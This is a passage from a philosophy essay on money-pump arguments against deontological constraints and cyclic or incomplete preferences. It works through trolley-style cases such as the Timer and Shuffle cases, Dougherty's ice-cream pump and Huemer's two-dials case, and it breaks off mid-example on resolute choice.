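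Kowalczyk finds a gap in this argument. Suppose Tomas knows that if he presses a, he will then press b and c, and that otherwise he will press nothing. Pressing a is then in effect choosing to drop somebody, which his constraint forbids. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* calls it bizarre that a right act could become wrong because it would lead to more right acts. But Tomas can answer that the acts together amount to something he thinks is wrong, so it matters whether he will do them all. Tomas's objection resembles the foresight reply to the Standard Money Pump, and Kowalczyk answers it the same way, with a sequence that works on an agent who looks ahead.

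### How the cycle arises

Compare the options two at a time, supposing in each case that Tomas has only those two:

1. **Button a or nothing.** Pressing a cuts A's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto requires him to press it.
2. **Buttons a and b, or only a.** Adding b cuts B's risk from 2/3 to 1/3. A's risk is 1/3 either way and C's is 2/3 either way. He should add b.
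3. **All three buttons, or only a and b.** Adding c does the same for C and leaves A and B at 1/3. He should add c.
4. **Nothing, or all three buttons.** This choice affects three people, so One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto doesn't apply. Pressing all three is certain to drop someone, as in Opaque Footbridge, so his constraint requires him to press nothing.

If "<" means that Tomas should choose the option on the right when the one on the left is the only alternative, then:

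nothing < a < a and b < all three < nothing

Willenken found cycles in commonsense morality by comparing different kinds of reasons, such as keeping a promise and saving a life. Here every option concerns the same three people and the same danger, and the cycle comes from applying one principle to choices that affect one person and a different principle to choices that affect a group.

### The Timer Case

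The Timer Case uses the same two tracks, but a timer replaces the buttons. Tomas gets a chance to stop it every half hour. The time at which he stops it determines who moves to the second track:

| Tomas stops the timer at | Who moves | A's risk of death | B's risk | C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatized | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
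| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Tomas knows all this at 12:00 and works backward:

1. At 13:30, stopping the timer would cut A's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affect nobody else. He would stop it.
2. At 13:00, letting the timer run therefore means moving only A. Stopping it would move B as well, cutting B's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaving the other two risks unchanged. He would stop it.
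3. At 12:30, letting it run therefore means moving A and B. Stopping it would cut C's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affect nobody else. He would stop it.
4. At 12:00, letting it run therefore means moving all three, which gives each a 1/3 risk but is certain to drop one of them. Stopping it leaves each with a 2/3 risk, and a mild trauma if they survive. This choice affects all three, so his constraint decides it, and he stops the timer.

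The trolley then kills the two people on the first track, and the person on the footbridge survives with a trauma. If Tomas had never touched the timer, the same two would have died and the survivor would have been unharmed, so he has violated Sequential Pareto.

The case has the form of the Upfront Money Pump, in which the drinker pays at once because she foresees what she would otherwise do. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* extends that pump to cycles with any number of options. The agent starts with one option, and the exploiter first offers to leave her alone with it for a fee. He then offers her the other options in order, starting with the one she ranks just below her own. For Tomas, the starting option is that nobody moves, and the fee is the survivor's trauma. The next options are that all three move, then that A and B move, then that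 only A moves.

The result even fits Gustafsson's narrow definition of a money pump, except that someone else bears the loss. Tomas could have kept the starting option by doing nothing, but he ends with a worse version of it. The trauma could also be as serious as a broken leg, because his reasoning at 12:00 is the same as long as he thinks injuring the survivor is less wrong than dropping someone.

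### Premises a deontologist could reject

Besides the constraint itself, Kowalczyk's argument uses four premises:

- One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto.
- **Harmony:** moving all three people deserves the same verdict as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.
- **Trust:** if Tomas has acted permissibly so far, he expects to act permissibly later.
- Sequential Pareto.

Some commenters on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* reject the exercise altogether. One follows rules such as "Don't lie" because they suit agents with limited time and knowledge, and never expects to face the post's scenario of a trolley and a suitcase full of sand. Another values commitments because they help people trust and coordinate. The post's author replies that this is a form of consequentialism, since it justifies rules by their good effects. The argument is meant for people who would keep the constraint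 even if breaking it were guaranteed to produce better results overall.

#### Trust

Kowalczyk takes this premise to be plausible but says there isn't space to defend it. It is the moral counterpart of the limited trust assumed in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's proof by contradiction, and it is enough here for the same reason, since stopping the timer ends the sequence.

Tomas could escape by expecting to let the timer run to the end. But then he would have to expect that at 13:30, having done nothing wrong, he would refuse to halve A's risk of death, even though halving it would affect nobody else. He could avoid causing the trauma only by predicting that he would wrong A. That doesn't defend his principles, so this premise is a poor one to reject.

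#### Sequential Pareto

In Case Two, Iris could say that her two courses of action had different outcomes, because killing a known person differs from killing an unknown one. Tomas can't reply this way, because whether he stops the timer at 12:00 or never touches it, nobody moves, he drops nobody, and the trolley kills the same two people.

Just as Iris could say that pushing at 13:00 isn't a real alternative, he could say instead that letting the timer run isn't one, because it would require him to neglect A at 13:30. But it would be hard to explain to A that he rules out the harmless course because he would help A if he reached 13:30, and then stops at 12:00, which leaves A without that help.

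He might add Sequential Pareto to his principles, which would forbid him to stop the timer at 12:00. But letting it run would lead him to drop someone at 12:30, which his constraint forbids. He would then have no permitted option at 12:00, like Sylvia with her clashing promises.

#### Harmony

Kowalczyk supports harmony by pointing out that pressing all three buttons has the same outcome as pushing the lever. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* adds a single button that lowers a stick onto the other three. If Tomas may press the three buttons, he may surely press the single button instead. The single button's only effect is to drop someone and save the other two, so the post concludes that he may push the lever too.

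A deontologist can resist this because the two cases differ in what the victim's death contributes. In Opaque Footbridge, the other two live only because someone's body stops the trolley, whereas nobody's body is needed in Two Opaque Tracks. If C is on the first footbridge and Tomas leaves him there, the sand-filled suitcase falls instead, and C survives along with A and B on the second track. Tomas would leave C there if he knew where everyone was, and he moves C only because C is probably on the track.

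Someone whose constraint forbids using people as a means could therefore press all three buttons and still refuse to push the lever, which breaks the cycle. In the Timer Case, she lets the timer run at 12:00 and stops it at 12:30, which gives everyone a 2/3 chance of survival and traumatizes nobody.

Redesigning the case wouldn't easily remove this difference. If sand couldn't stop the trolley, moving A alone wouldn't save him when he was on the track. His survival would depend on whether Tomas also moved the others, so the buttons would no longer affect one person each, and One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto wouldn't apply to them.

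This reply doesn't help Tomas if his constraint forbids killing in general, since C dies in the falling suitcase whether or not anyone needed him there. The agent also still refuses to push the lever, even though it gives the three people exactly the same chances as the buttons and they would all want her to push it. But she accepted that when she adopted ex-post deontology, so the Timer Case doesn't make her position any worse.

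#### One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto

Kowalczyk accuses a deontologist who gives up this principle of *causal fetishism*, which means caring more about how an outcome is caused than about the only person it affects. Someone who refuses to kill A to save B and C in Transparent Footbridge can credibly say that he refuses out of concern for A, but someone who refuses to press button a can't, because pressing it is in A's interest.

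The simplest reply is that A hasn't consented. One commenter on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* holds that without consent, one may sacrifice only oneself. Kowalczyk discusses a similar objection about giving a life-saving blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness. The answer is that losing one's autonomy is itself a harm. If the loss is large, the transfusion isn't better for the patient, so no Pareto principle requires it. If it is slight, giving the transfusion seems right.

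Unlike the Witness, A hasn't refused anything. A deontologist may insist that this isn't enough, but then she should also object when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger and the operation cuts the stranger's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

Another commenter points out that pushing doesn't improve everyone's prospects, because it is certainly worse for the person in the footbridge suitcase. The same can be said of the buttons if we identify people by position. The person on the first footbridge is safe if Tomas does nothing but has a 1/3 risk of death if he presses a, since that person may be A. Each person on the track is certain to die if Tomas does nothing but has a 1/3 chance of survival if he presses a. The button therefore makes things worse for one of the three people it affects.

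The philosopher Anna Mahtani has used a puzzle of this kind to argue that claims about everyone's prospects are incoherent as they stand. Kowalczyk is not much troubled by it, since it resembles a familiar puzzle in the logic of knowledge and probably has a similar solution. One can also state the principle in terms of objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Suppose Tomas must choose before a random device shuffles the suitcases. Whoever will end up on the footbridge now has a 1/3 chance of ending up there, however we describe him. The objection therefore gives us reason to be careful about which probabilities we use, but it doesn't defeat the principle.

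Steuwer's relational account of constraints, published in 2023, might offer a better defense. On this account, Tomas could say that he cares about how he treats A, not about causes as such. But A is also the only person he could help. The account would have to explain how Tomas wrongs A by improving A's chances, when A would want him to press the button.

Tomas could also give up the principle only where following it would make it certain that he kills someone. He would then move A and B but not C. This allows him to help one person alone, as the surgeon does, but it is unfair to C, whose case differs from the other two only in coming last. Tomas could choose the excluded person by lot, but he would still have to refuse someone better odds even though giving them would make nobody else worse off.

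### A constraint that only removes acts

The cycle arises because Tomas's constraint depends on the alternatives. It forbids moving all three people when the alternative is moving nobody, but not when the alternative is moving A and B. If it forbade an act whatever the alternatives, the earlier derivation would apply, and he would never end up with a soured version of something he could have had through permitted acts.

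How he fares depends on which acts the constraint removes:

| Tomas's constraint | When he stops the timer | Chance of survival for A, B, C | Needless trauma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way whenever a choice affects one person | 12:00 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |
| Removes acts that are certain to kill | 13:00 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | No |
| Removes acts that might kill | Never | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | No |

If the constraint forbids acts that are certain to kill, Tomas may not stop the timer at 12:30, but he may at 13:00. At 12:00 he therefore compares stopping it immediately with moving A and B later, and waiting is better for all three. If the constraint forbids any act that might kill, he may not stop the timer at 12:30, 13:00 or 13:30, and he has no reason to stop it at 12:00. Neither version wastes anything, but both violate One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto. At 12:30, stopping the timer would reduce C's risk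 from 2/3 to 1/3, but Tomas lets it run.

The version that rules out only acts that are certain to kill has another weakness when Tomas has the three buttons instead of the timer. Each button has a 1/3 chance of killing the person it moves, so he may press them one after another. He then certainly drops someone, which he would have refused to do by pushing a lever. If he counts the earlier presses against the last one, he has the ferry captain's problem again, because he may not press c, although a stranger who arrived with only that button would be allowed to.

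The version of the constraint that forbids every act that might kill avoids this problem because it forbids each button press on its own. It is the version least vulnerable to money pumps, but it also forbids the risky operation on the unconscious stranger.

### When everyone knows who is where

All the problems so far involve uncertainty, so a deontologist might accept a Pareto principle only when the facts are known. Kowalczyk calls this *minimally Paretian deontology*, the view that one should choose the option whose outcome is best for everyone, if there is one, even if that means harming someone in a way that would otherwise be wrong. In the typical case, a person will die whatever the agent does. If killing him saves someone else and makes nobody worse off, this view requires the agent to kill him.

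The Shuffle Case is meant to show that this view also leads to a cycle. Three people, A, B and C, are in plain sight, one on the footbridge and two on the track, and they change places on a schedule that everyone knows. On the hour, the agent, Dana, may leave, which stops the shuffle. On the half hour, she may push a button that drops whoever is on the footbridge and saves the other two.

| Time | On the footbridge | Dana's act | Result |
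|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | Leaves | A lives with a mild trauma; B and C die |
| 10:30 | A | Pushes | Dana kills A; B and C live |
| 11:00 | B | Leaves | B lives; A and C die |
| 11:30 | B | Pushes | Dana kills B; A and C live |
| 12:00 | C | Leaves | C lives; A and B die |
| 12:30 | C | Pushes | Dana kills C; A and B live |
| Afterward | A | Waits to the end | A lives; B and C die |

At 12:30, C will die whether Dana pushes or waits, and A will live either way. Pushing saves B, so she should push. So at 12:00, if she leaves, A and B will die, and if she waits, she will kill C to save them. Waiting is worse for C, so her constraint applies, and she should leave. At 11:30, B will die and C will live whether she pushes or waits. Pushing saves A, so she should push. By the same reasoning, she should leave at 11:00, push at 10:30 and leave at 10:00.

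She leaves immediately, A survives with a trauma, and B and C die. If she had waited to the end, B and C would still have died, but A would have been unharmed. She has violated Sequential Pareto even though she knew at every moment who was where.

Kowalczyk's argument depends on the idea that Dana merely withdraws aid by leaving, and so allows deaths rather than causing them. A deontologist could question this, because leaving also stops the shuffle and so fixes who is on the track when the trolley comes. If leaving at 12:00 counts as killing A and B, the constraint no longer favors leaving over killing C alone, and the cycle breaks.

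Dana could also refuse to ever push. She would then wait until the end, because leaving at 10:00 only adds a trauma, and leaving later only changes who survives. But at 12:30 she would let B die to avoid killing C, who is about to die anyway. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* makes this harder to accept by supposing that the fall would be less painful for C than being hit by the trolley. Pushing would then be better for both B and C, but Dana would still refuse.

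## What does an agent lose by refusing to trade?

Refusing to trade looks like the simplest defense against a money pump. Tomas would have injured nobody if he had never touched the timer, and the coffee drinker would have kept her free cup if she had turned down every offer. But an agent can refuse for different reasons, and her reason affects the outcome she gets.

A sophisticated agent turns down an offer if she prefers what she expects to get by refusing. Another agent refuses any soured version of something she has or used to have, since accepting it would complete the pump. A third agent refuses every offer.

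Suppose the drinker, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, tries each policy in the two main pumps:

| Why she refuses | Standard Money Pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | C | A−, so she pays |
| Memory, without looking ahead | B | C |
| Memory, while also looking ahead | A | B |
| She refuses everything | A | A |

The agent's foresight protects her in the Standard Money Pump, where she stops at C because she knows that taking B would lead to A−, but it is why she pays in the Upfront Money Pump.

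If she refuses by memory in the Standard Money Pump, she trades A for C and C for B, then turns down A− because she used to have A. If she also looks ahead, she refuses the first trade, because she knows she would otherwise stop at B, and she prefers A to B. In the Upfront Money Pump, she turns down A− immediately because she is holding A. She never pays the fee, but if she looks ahead she then takes B, which she ranks below A−.

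Refusing everything leaves her with A in both pumps, and even an exploiter who repeats his offers gets nothing from her. But she also passes up C, which she prefers to A and could have had for free. She would even refuse to swap A for the same cup plus a dollar. This policy works only if she starts with something to keep. In Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump, she must begin by picking one of three pairs of cups, so she can't decline.

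### Noticing the pattern

Schick suggested in 1986 that an agent can notice that someone is money-pumping her and refuse to pay for any more deals. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy describes her as realizing this after a trade or two. She doesn't need to know the sequence of trades in advance, so this defense is useful against a swindler who doesn't reveal his plans.

How much refusing helps depends on when the agent notices the pump. In the original version of the academic's story, which Levy quotes, Mr. S. pays $25 to move from an assistant to an associate professorship, and another $25 to move to a full professorship. The department head then offers to sell him the assistant professorship again. Suppose Mr. S. sees what is happening and refuses. He avoids paying for a job he could have kept for free, but he has still paid $50 to exchange the assistant professorship for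 the full one, which he likes less. If his preference for the assistant professorship is worth more than $25 to him, he would even be better off by his own ranking if he made the third trade.

An agent who knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the money pump by refusing the first offer, but only if refusing lets her keep what she has.

### Dougherty's pump for people who refuse

Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, designed his pump, with its separate units of three goods, so that refusing the first trade doesn't settle what happens next. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. Mr. Whippee announces that he will offer her three trades:

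1. A pint of vanilla and a small fee for a pint of strawberry.
2. A pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate.
3. A pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla.

She can accept or refuse each one separately, so there are eight possible results:

| Trades she accepts | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Pays the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Only 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Only 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
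| Only 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Jones can decide about the first trade without predicting her later choices. Whatever she does about the other two, accepting the first gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla and a little less money than refusing it. She prefers that exchange, so accepting is better for her in all four cases, and decision theorists call such an option *dominant*. Accepting the second and third trades is dominant for the same reason, so she accepts all three and ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fee.

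She can foresee this, but that gives her no reason to refuse the first trade. If she expects to accept the other two, refusing the first would leave her with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry. She would rather pay the fee and have one of each.

Refusing every trade protects Jones from losing the fee, so she does better than if she had accepted them all. But she does worse than if she had made any one trade and refused the other two. Accepting only the third, for example, would have replaced her chocolate with a second pint of vanilla for free, and she prefers vanilla.

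Jones still loses if she recognizes the scheme halfway through. If she accepts the first two trades and then stops, she has given up a pint of vanilla and a fee for a pint of chocolate. She prefers vanilla to chocolate even without the fee, so she would rather have made no trades. By her own comparisons she should stop after exactly one trade, but once she has made one, she prefers to make another.

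Dougherty admits the limits that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out. He can't see how to extend the argument to Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but not when she has at least two. The argument also fails if the trades influence one another. If accepting the first would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she is choosing between all three trades and none, and she should refuse them all.

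The independence of the trades matters most for an agent who refuses on principle. Dougherty gets this independence by assuming that Jones's preferences don't change and that she bases each choice only on them. An agent with a policy of never trading doesn't choose that way, so she doesn't lose money to the pump. But she must act against a preference three times, each time turning down an exchange she would prefer to make whatever else happened.

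Unlike Jones's preferences between flavors, constraints often depend on the rest of the situation. Whether Ana may go home from the hospital depends on whether her friend is still waiting for her, so an exploiter couldn't treat her duties as separate goods to trade one by one.

### One choice among three options

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the discussion of refusing is irrelevant. As Levy recounts the argument, Mr. S. now faces a single choice among the three professorships, with no trade to decline. Whatever he picks, he prefers one of the others. The story of the greedy department head only illustrates this defect in his preferences.

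Gustafsson suggests that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may have intended no more than this when they introduced the example. David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, made a similar point about a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone can refuse to do business with the bookmaker, but a person who is open to such bets still holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

Levy replies that the argument assumes too much about choices among three options. Mr. S. has preferences between the jobs two at a time, and those may not determine what he prefers when all three are available. Levy uses John Broome's example of Maurice:

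- Between mountaineering and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers Rome.
- Between Rome and staying at home, he prefers home.
- Between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would seem cowardly.

If Maurice can choose among all three, he may happily go to Rome, since that would seem cultured and not cowardly. Gustafsson answered a related worry by stipulating that the agent must choose something. Levy points out that this guarantees the agent will make a choice, but not that he will prefer another option to the one he chose.

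Maurice's preferences are arguably not cyclic, because staying at home instead of climbing is a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Levy accepts that this may be true of Maurice, but it can't be true of everybody, or no possible preferences would count as cyclic. So he considers an agent who rightly sees no important difference between getting C instead of A and getting C instead of B. He says that even she could regard C differently when A and B are both available, and so choose A without dissatisfaction. This step is less convincing, because if she doesn't care which option she rejects when she rejects only one, it is hard to see why she should care when she rejects two.

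Levy also says that an agent could avoid trouble by picking at random, although he doesn't claim that this makes her rational. The drinker has a less arbitrary method, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which permits her to choose any of the three cups. She will still prefer another cup to the one she picks, as Gustafsson would point out, but anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be reasonable already knows this. To persuade them, he would need to argue that choosing an option is irrational when you prefer another, even if the same is true of every option. A money pump is a different kind of objection, because it ends with the drinker paying for nothing.

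Adrian Piper also opposes Gustafsson, arguing in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that the money pump argument needs a sequence of choices over time. She says that his discussion never uses the word "consistency", and that decision theorists have failed to agree on a formal meaning for it in rational choice.

Levy's reply fits constraints better than it fits the coffee case, because constraints often depend on which alternatives are available, as Tomas's does. If he could choose among all his options at once, he might reasonably settle on moving two people. But the timer presents one option at a time, and he stops it at 12:00 no matter how sensibly he would have chosen from the full list. So a deontologist can accept everything Levy says about single choices and still need a defense against sequences of choices.

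### Refusing trades one doesn't prefer

The drinker and Jones strictly prefer to make every trade, so they lose something each time they refuse. An agent with ties in her preferences can lose less by refusing. Suppose a climber is indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 meters) and Monte Rosa (4,633), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061), but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. An exploiter could persuade her to swap Mont Blanc for Monte Rosa and Monte Rosa for Gran Paradiso, and then charge her to get Mont Blanc back. She can stop him by refusing any trade she doesn't strictly prefer to make. She loses nothing by doing so, since she is indifferent between the mountains in each swap she turns down.

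In 2010 Gustafsson devised a way around this refusal, using bets. A wheel can stop on red, blue or green:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Bet 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| Bet 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

The climber should prefer Bet 2 to Bet 1, because it gives her a better climb on green and a climb she likes equally on the other colors. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Bet 3 to Bet 2, because it gives her a better climb on blue, and Bet 1 to Bet 3, because it gives her a better climb on red. Her ties between climbs have led to a cycle of strict preferences between bets, so refusing to trade between options she likes equally no longer protects her.

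The climber comes from *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012), which objects that this method won't always work. She might believe that the wheel can't stop on red, which breaks the cycle. Her preferences might also depend on the event that decides the bet. Suppose that event is her fitness next year. If her fitness is excellent, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if it is mediocre, all three will be equally horrible. She will care which mountain she gets only if it is fair. So she has a strict preference between only two of the bets, and there is no cycle.

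Mongin adds that a wheel doesn't solve the problem, because the color doesn't determine her fitness. But we can compare the bets across all nine combinations of color and fitness. If she doesn't care about the colors and thinks every combination is possible, Bet 2 is better than Bet 1 when the wheel stops on green and her fitness is fair, and equally good otherwise. The other two comparisons work the same way, so we get the cycle again. Mongin's objection seems to limit the method only for people who care about the wheel itself or don't believe it is fair.

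### Never going below an option already turned down

An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when she has no preference between them and, unlike in a tie, a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference. Abraham's choice between obeying God and saving Isaac is an example. Completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, rules out such gaps. In the simplest argument against them, an agent has A, and there are gaps between A and B and between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. She may trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves her worse off than if she had kept A.

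Refusing every trade she doesn't strictly prefer would protect an agent from money pumps, but it would also tie her to whatever she started with. Participants in an online debate about money pumps proposed a less restrictive rule, that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may trade A for B, but she may not then take A−, because it is worse than A, which she has turned down.

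The debate concerns *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post addressed to AI safety researchers who conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions, and that the money pump for Completeness depends on an assumption that is likely false.

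In a comment, Gustafsson answered a proposal of this kind much as he answers the drinker who remembers her free cup. When the agent has B and can get A−, neither of the options she can still reach is better than A−, so she has no reason to rule it out. He adds that his case combines a pump that relies on Decision-Tree Separability with a separate defense of separability, and that the defense excludes the proposal. So the pump in his book doesn't by itself work against an agent who follows the rule. Whether he succeeds depends on whether it can be rational to choose by memory.

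The rule also protects the drinker, even though her preferences are cyclic. In the Standard Money Pump, she trades A for C and then refuses B, because she has turned down A, which she prefers to B. She keeps C. In the Upfront Money Pump, she refuses A−, so she must then refuse B, since she prefers A− to B, and then C, since she prefers B to C. She keeps A without paying, just as she would by refusing everything. But at the last offer she turns down C, which she prefers to A.

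With cyclic preferences, however, the rule can leave her without any permitted option. In the Three-Way Money Pump, she picks one of three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. She thereby turns down the cups in the other two. If she picks the first pair, she has turned down A, which she prefers to both A− and B. The other pairs have the same problem, so she will break the rule whichever pair she picks. An agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can avoid this if she knows the sequence and chance plays no part. At least one ending is such that she prefers no other to it, and if she heads for that ending, she turns down nothing better along the way.

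Chance causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth has a gap between working as a teacher and working as a gardener, and a $100 pay cut in either job doesn't give her a preference. A coin decides which jobs are available:

- After heads, she can teach with the pay cut or garden at full pay.
- After tails, she can teach at full pay or garden with the pay cut.

The rule allows Ruth to teach with the pay cut if the coin lands heads and to garden with the pay cut if it lands tails, because she turned down nothing beforehand. But if she would make both choices, she faces an even chance of each job with a pay cut. Gardening after heads and teaching after tails would have given her an even chance of each job at full pay.

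She could avoid this by choosing a plan for both results before the coin lands. Her choice after heads would then depend on what she would have done after tails, although the coin has already ruled tails out. This departs further from separability than the original rule did, because she has to consider options she never had as well as those she gave up.

Critics add that the rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. Once Ruth has given up a teaching job at full pay, she will act as if she preferred gardening to any teaching job that pays less. After many such decisions, an observer might struggle to tell her from someone who had a definite ranking all along. But the ranking she appears to have would depend on the order of the offers, and she would have kept the gaps in her preferences until she had to act on them. Defenders can also say that changing one's preferences to fit an axiom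 means giving up something one cares about, which may be worse than refusing an occasional trade.

For a constrained agent, refusing to trade may itself be wrong. Ana canceled lunch with a friend to donate a kidney, then went home instead. A $20 taxi would still take her to the lunch. Arriving late and $20 poorer is worse than the lunch she turned down that morning, so the rule forbids the taxi. But her friend is still at the restaurant, and her promise requires her to go. If she refuses the taxi, she saves $20 but wrongs her friend, whereas the drinker can refuse a cup without wronging anyone.

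### Two dials

The harm from refusing to trade can fall entirely on the people a constraint protects. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) imagines that Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are being unjustly tortured with electric shocks. Mary can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first increases A's current and reduces B's by twice as much. The second increases B's current and reduces A's by twice as much. Huemer puts A's pain at 4 and B's at 1 after the first dial, and both at 2 after the second, so each must start at 3.

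| What Mary does | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Turns neither dial | 3 | 3 |
| Turns only the first | 4 | 1 |
| Turns only the second | 1 | 4 |
| Turns both | 2 | 2 |

Huemer uses the case against a modest principle he calls Weak Deontology, which holds that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. The principle leaves open which ways are wrong and whether a vastly greater benefit could justify them. Turning the first dial harms A as a means of helping B, and turning the second harms B as a means of helping A. If Mary refuses to turn either dial, both prisoners stay at 3 when both could have been at 2.

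Mary is consistent. Her constraint removes the same two moves at every point, so by the earlier derivation she reaches the best ending available through permitted moves. Nobody can make her pay to end up where she started. Foresight doesn't change her answer, because she already knows that turning both dials would help both men. Unlike in the suitcase cases, it is certain who gains and who loses.

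Huemer's argument that Mary's refusal is a mistake relies on two principles. The first is that if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. The second act must be wrong given the first, because acts that are wrong separately can be permissible together. For example, someone may have to cut two wires simultaneously to defuse a bomb, when it would be wrong to cut only one. The other principle is that whether behavior is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two. If a single dial reduced both prisoners' pain from 3 to 2, Mary could surely turn it, and Huemer thinks it absurd to forbid her from producing the same effect with two dials. Yet if Weak Deontology forbids turning each dial, even given that she turns the other, the first principle implies that she may not turn both.

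#### Does the second dial really harm B?

A deontologist might say that Mary doesn't harm B when she turns both dials, because his pain falls from 3 to 2 overall. Huemer replies with a case in which a torture machine is malfunctioning, so the victim's pain is steadily falling, and a sadist named Jane turns up the current to slow the decline. Jane can't excuse herself by saying that the victim's pain fell overall, because she made it higher than it would otherwise have been, as Mary does to B.

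Saying that the second dial compensates A for the first doesn't help either. Someone who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to pay the first one back. Huemer also uses Thomson's case of a doctor who has poisoned five patients and regrets it, but still may not kill a healthy patient for the organs that would save them.

The most promising reply is that acts are exempt from the constraint if together they benefit everyone they affect. Huemer considers this ad hoc and tests it with a variant of Mary's case. Suppose she finds A at 4 and B at 1, with only the second dial available. She knows that someone turned the first dial but can't remember whether it was she or another guard. Huemer finds it implausible that she would have to investigate before deciding whether she may turn up B's current. The two men are in the same position whoever turned it, and he thinks they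 have the same rights. His view is close to an ethical version of separability, since he denies that Mary's own earlier act can change what she may do to B now.

Huemer then lengthens the time between the two turns. Mary turns the first dial and quits her job. Ten years later she meets the same two prisoners in a different prison, on similar machines, and turns the second dial. Huemer says that if the first turn doesn't justify the second after ten years, it doesn't justify it after one second either.

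A deontologist can resist this argument by appealing to Mary's intentions. Huemer supposes that she would have turned each dial even if she couldn't turn the other, perhaps because she is a consequentialist, so she is willing to leave A at 4. Someone who turns the first dial only because she is about to turn the second is not willing to do that, and A has much less to complain about. In the ten-year case Mary had no such plan, so the verdict there needn't apply to someone who has one.

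#### Consent

Perhaps each prisoner would accept his own increase on condition that the other gets one too. Turning both dials would then be permissible, and refusing would protect nobody. But Huemer points out that A might be so indignant at being tortured at all that he agrees only to the dial that reduces his own pain, and B might do the same. Neither would be irrational, since a man can prefer a punch in the nose to a bullet without consenting to the punch. If Mary needs their consent, she must leave both prisoners at 3, although both would prefer that she turn both dials.

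Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way out, since a consequentialist approves of turning each dial separately and of turning both together. He admits that most people will find this uncomfortable and he can say little to reassure them about killing a healthy patient for organs.

#### One second apart

Ex-ante deontology gives a better answer if Mary can turn both dials at the same moment, one with each hand. Turning both is better for A and for B, so the view requires her to do so. If she has to turn them one after the other, the view doesn't lead her to turn both. After the first dial, A is at 4 and B is at 1. Turning the second would raise B to 2, against his interest, so her constraint forbids it. She foresees that she would stop after the first dial and leave A worse off than before, so she doesn't turn it.

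Suppose someone offers her a third control that lowers each man's pain from level 3 to 2.5 for a fee of $20. It harms nobody, so she may use it, and she will pay if she cares enough about the prisoners. She could have lowered both men's pain to 2 for free with the two dials. Like Mac when he hired the contractor, she can say that those moves were forbidden to her. But Mac's rule at least protected a victim who wanted to live, whereas A and B would both have asked her to turn the dials.

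## Does sticking to a plan work better?

When Mary has to turn her two dials one after the other, ex-ante deontology leaves each prisoner's pain at 3, because she expects that she would stop after the first dial. If she could rely on herself to turn the second, she would turn both, and each man's pain would fall to 2. Resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when reconsidering would favor abandoning it, would make her reliable in this way.

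### Losing a dollar through foresight

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes a bet on an urn in which an agent loses out because she correctly predicts her own choices. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose Vera, who prefers known odds, treats a bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, as if it had a 1/4 chance of winning. (This figure and the small payments are illustrations.) Someone will flip a coin and draw one ball. Vera has two options:

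- **Take a ticket now.** It pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- **Wait for the coin.** She can then bet on red, with a $100 prize. Or she can take $2 plus a bet with the same prize on black after heads, or on yellow after tails.

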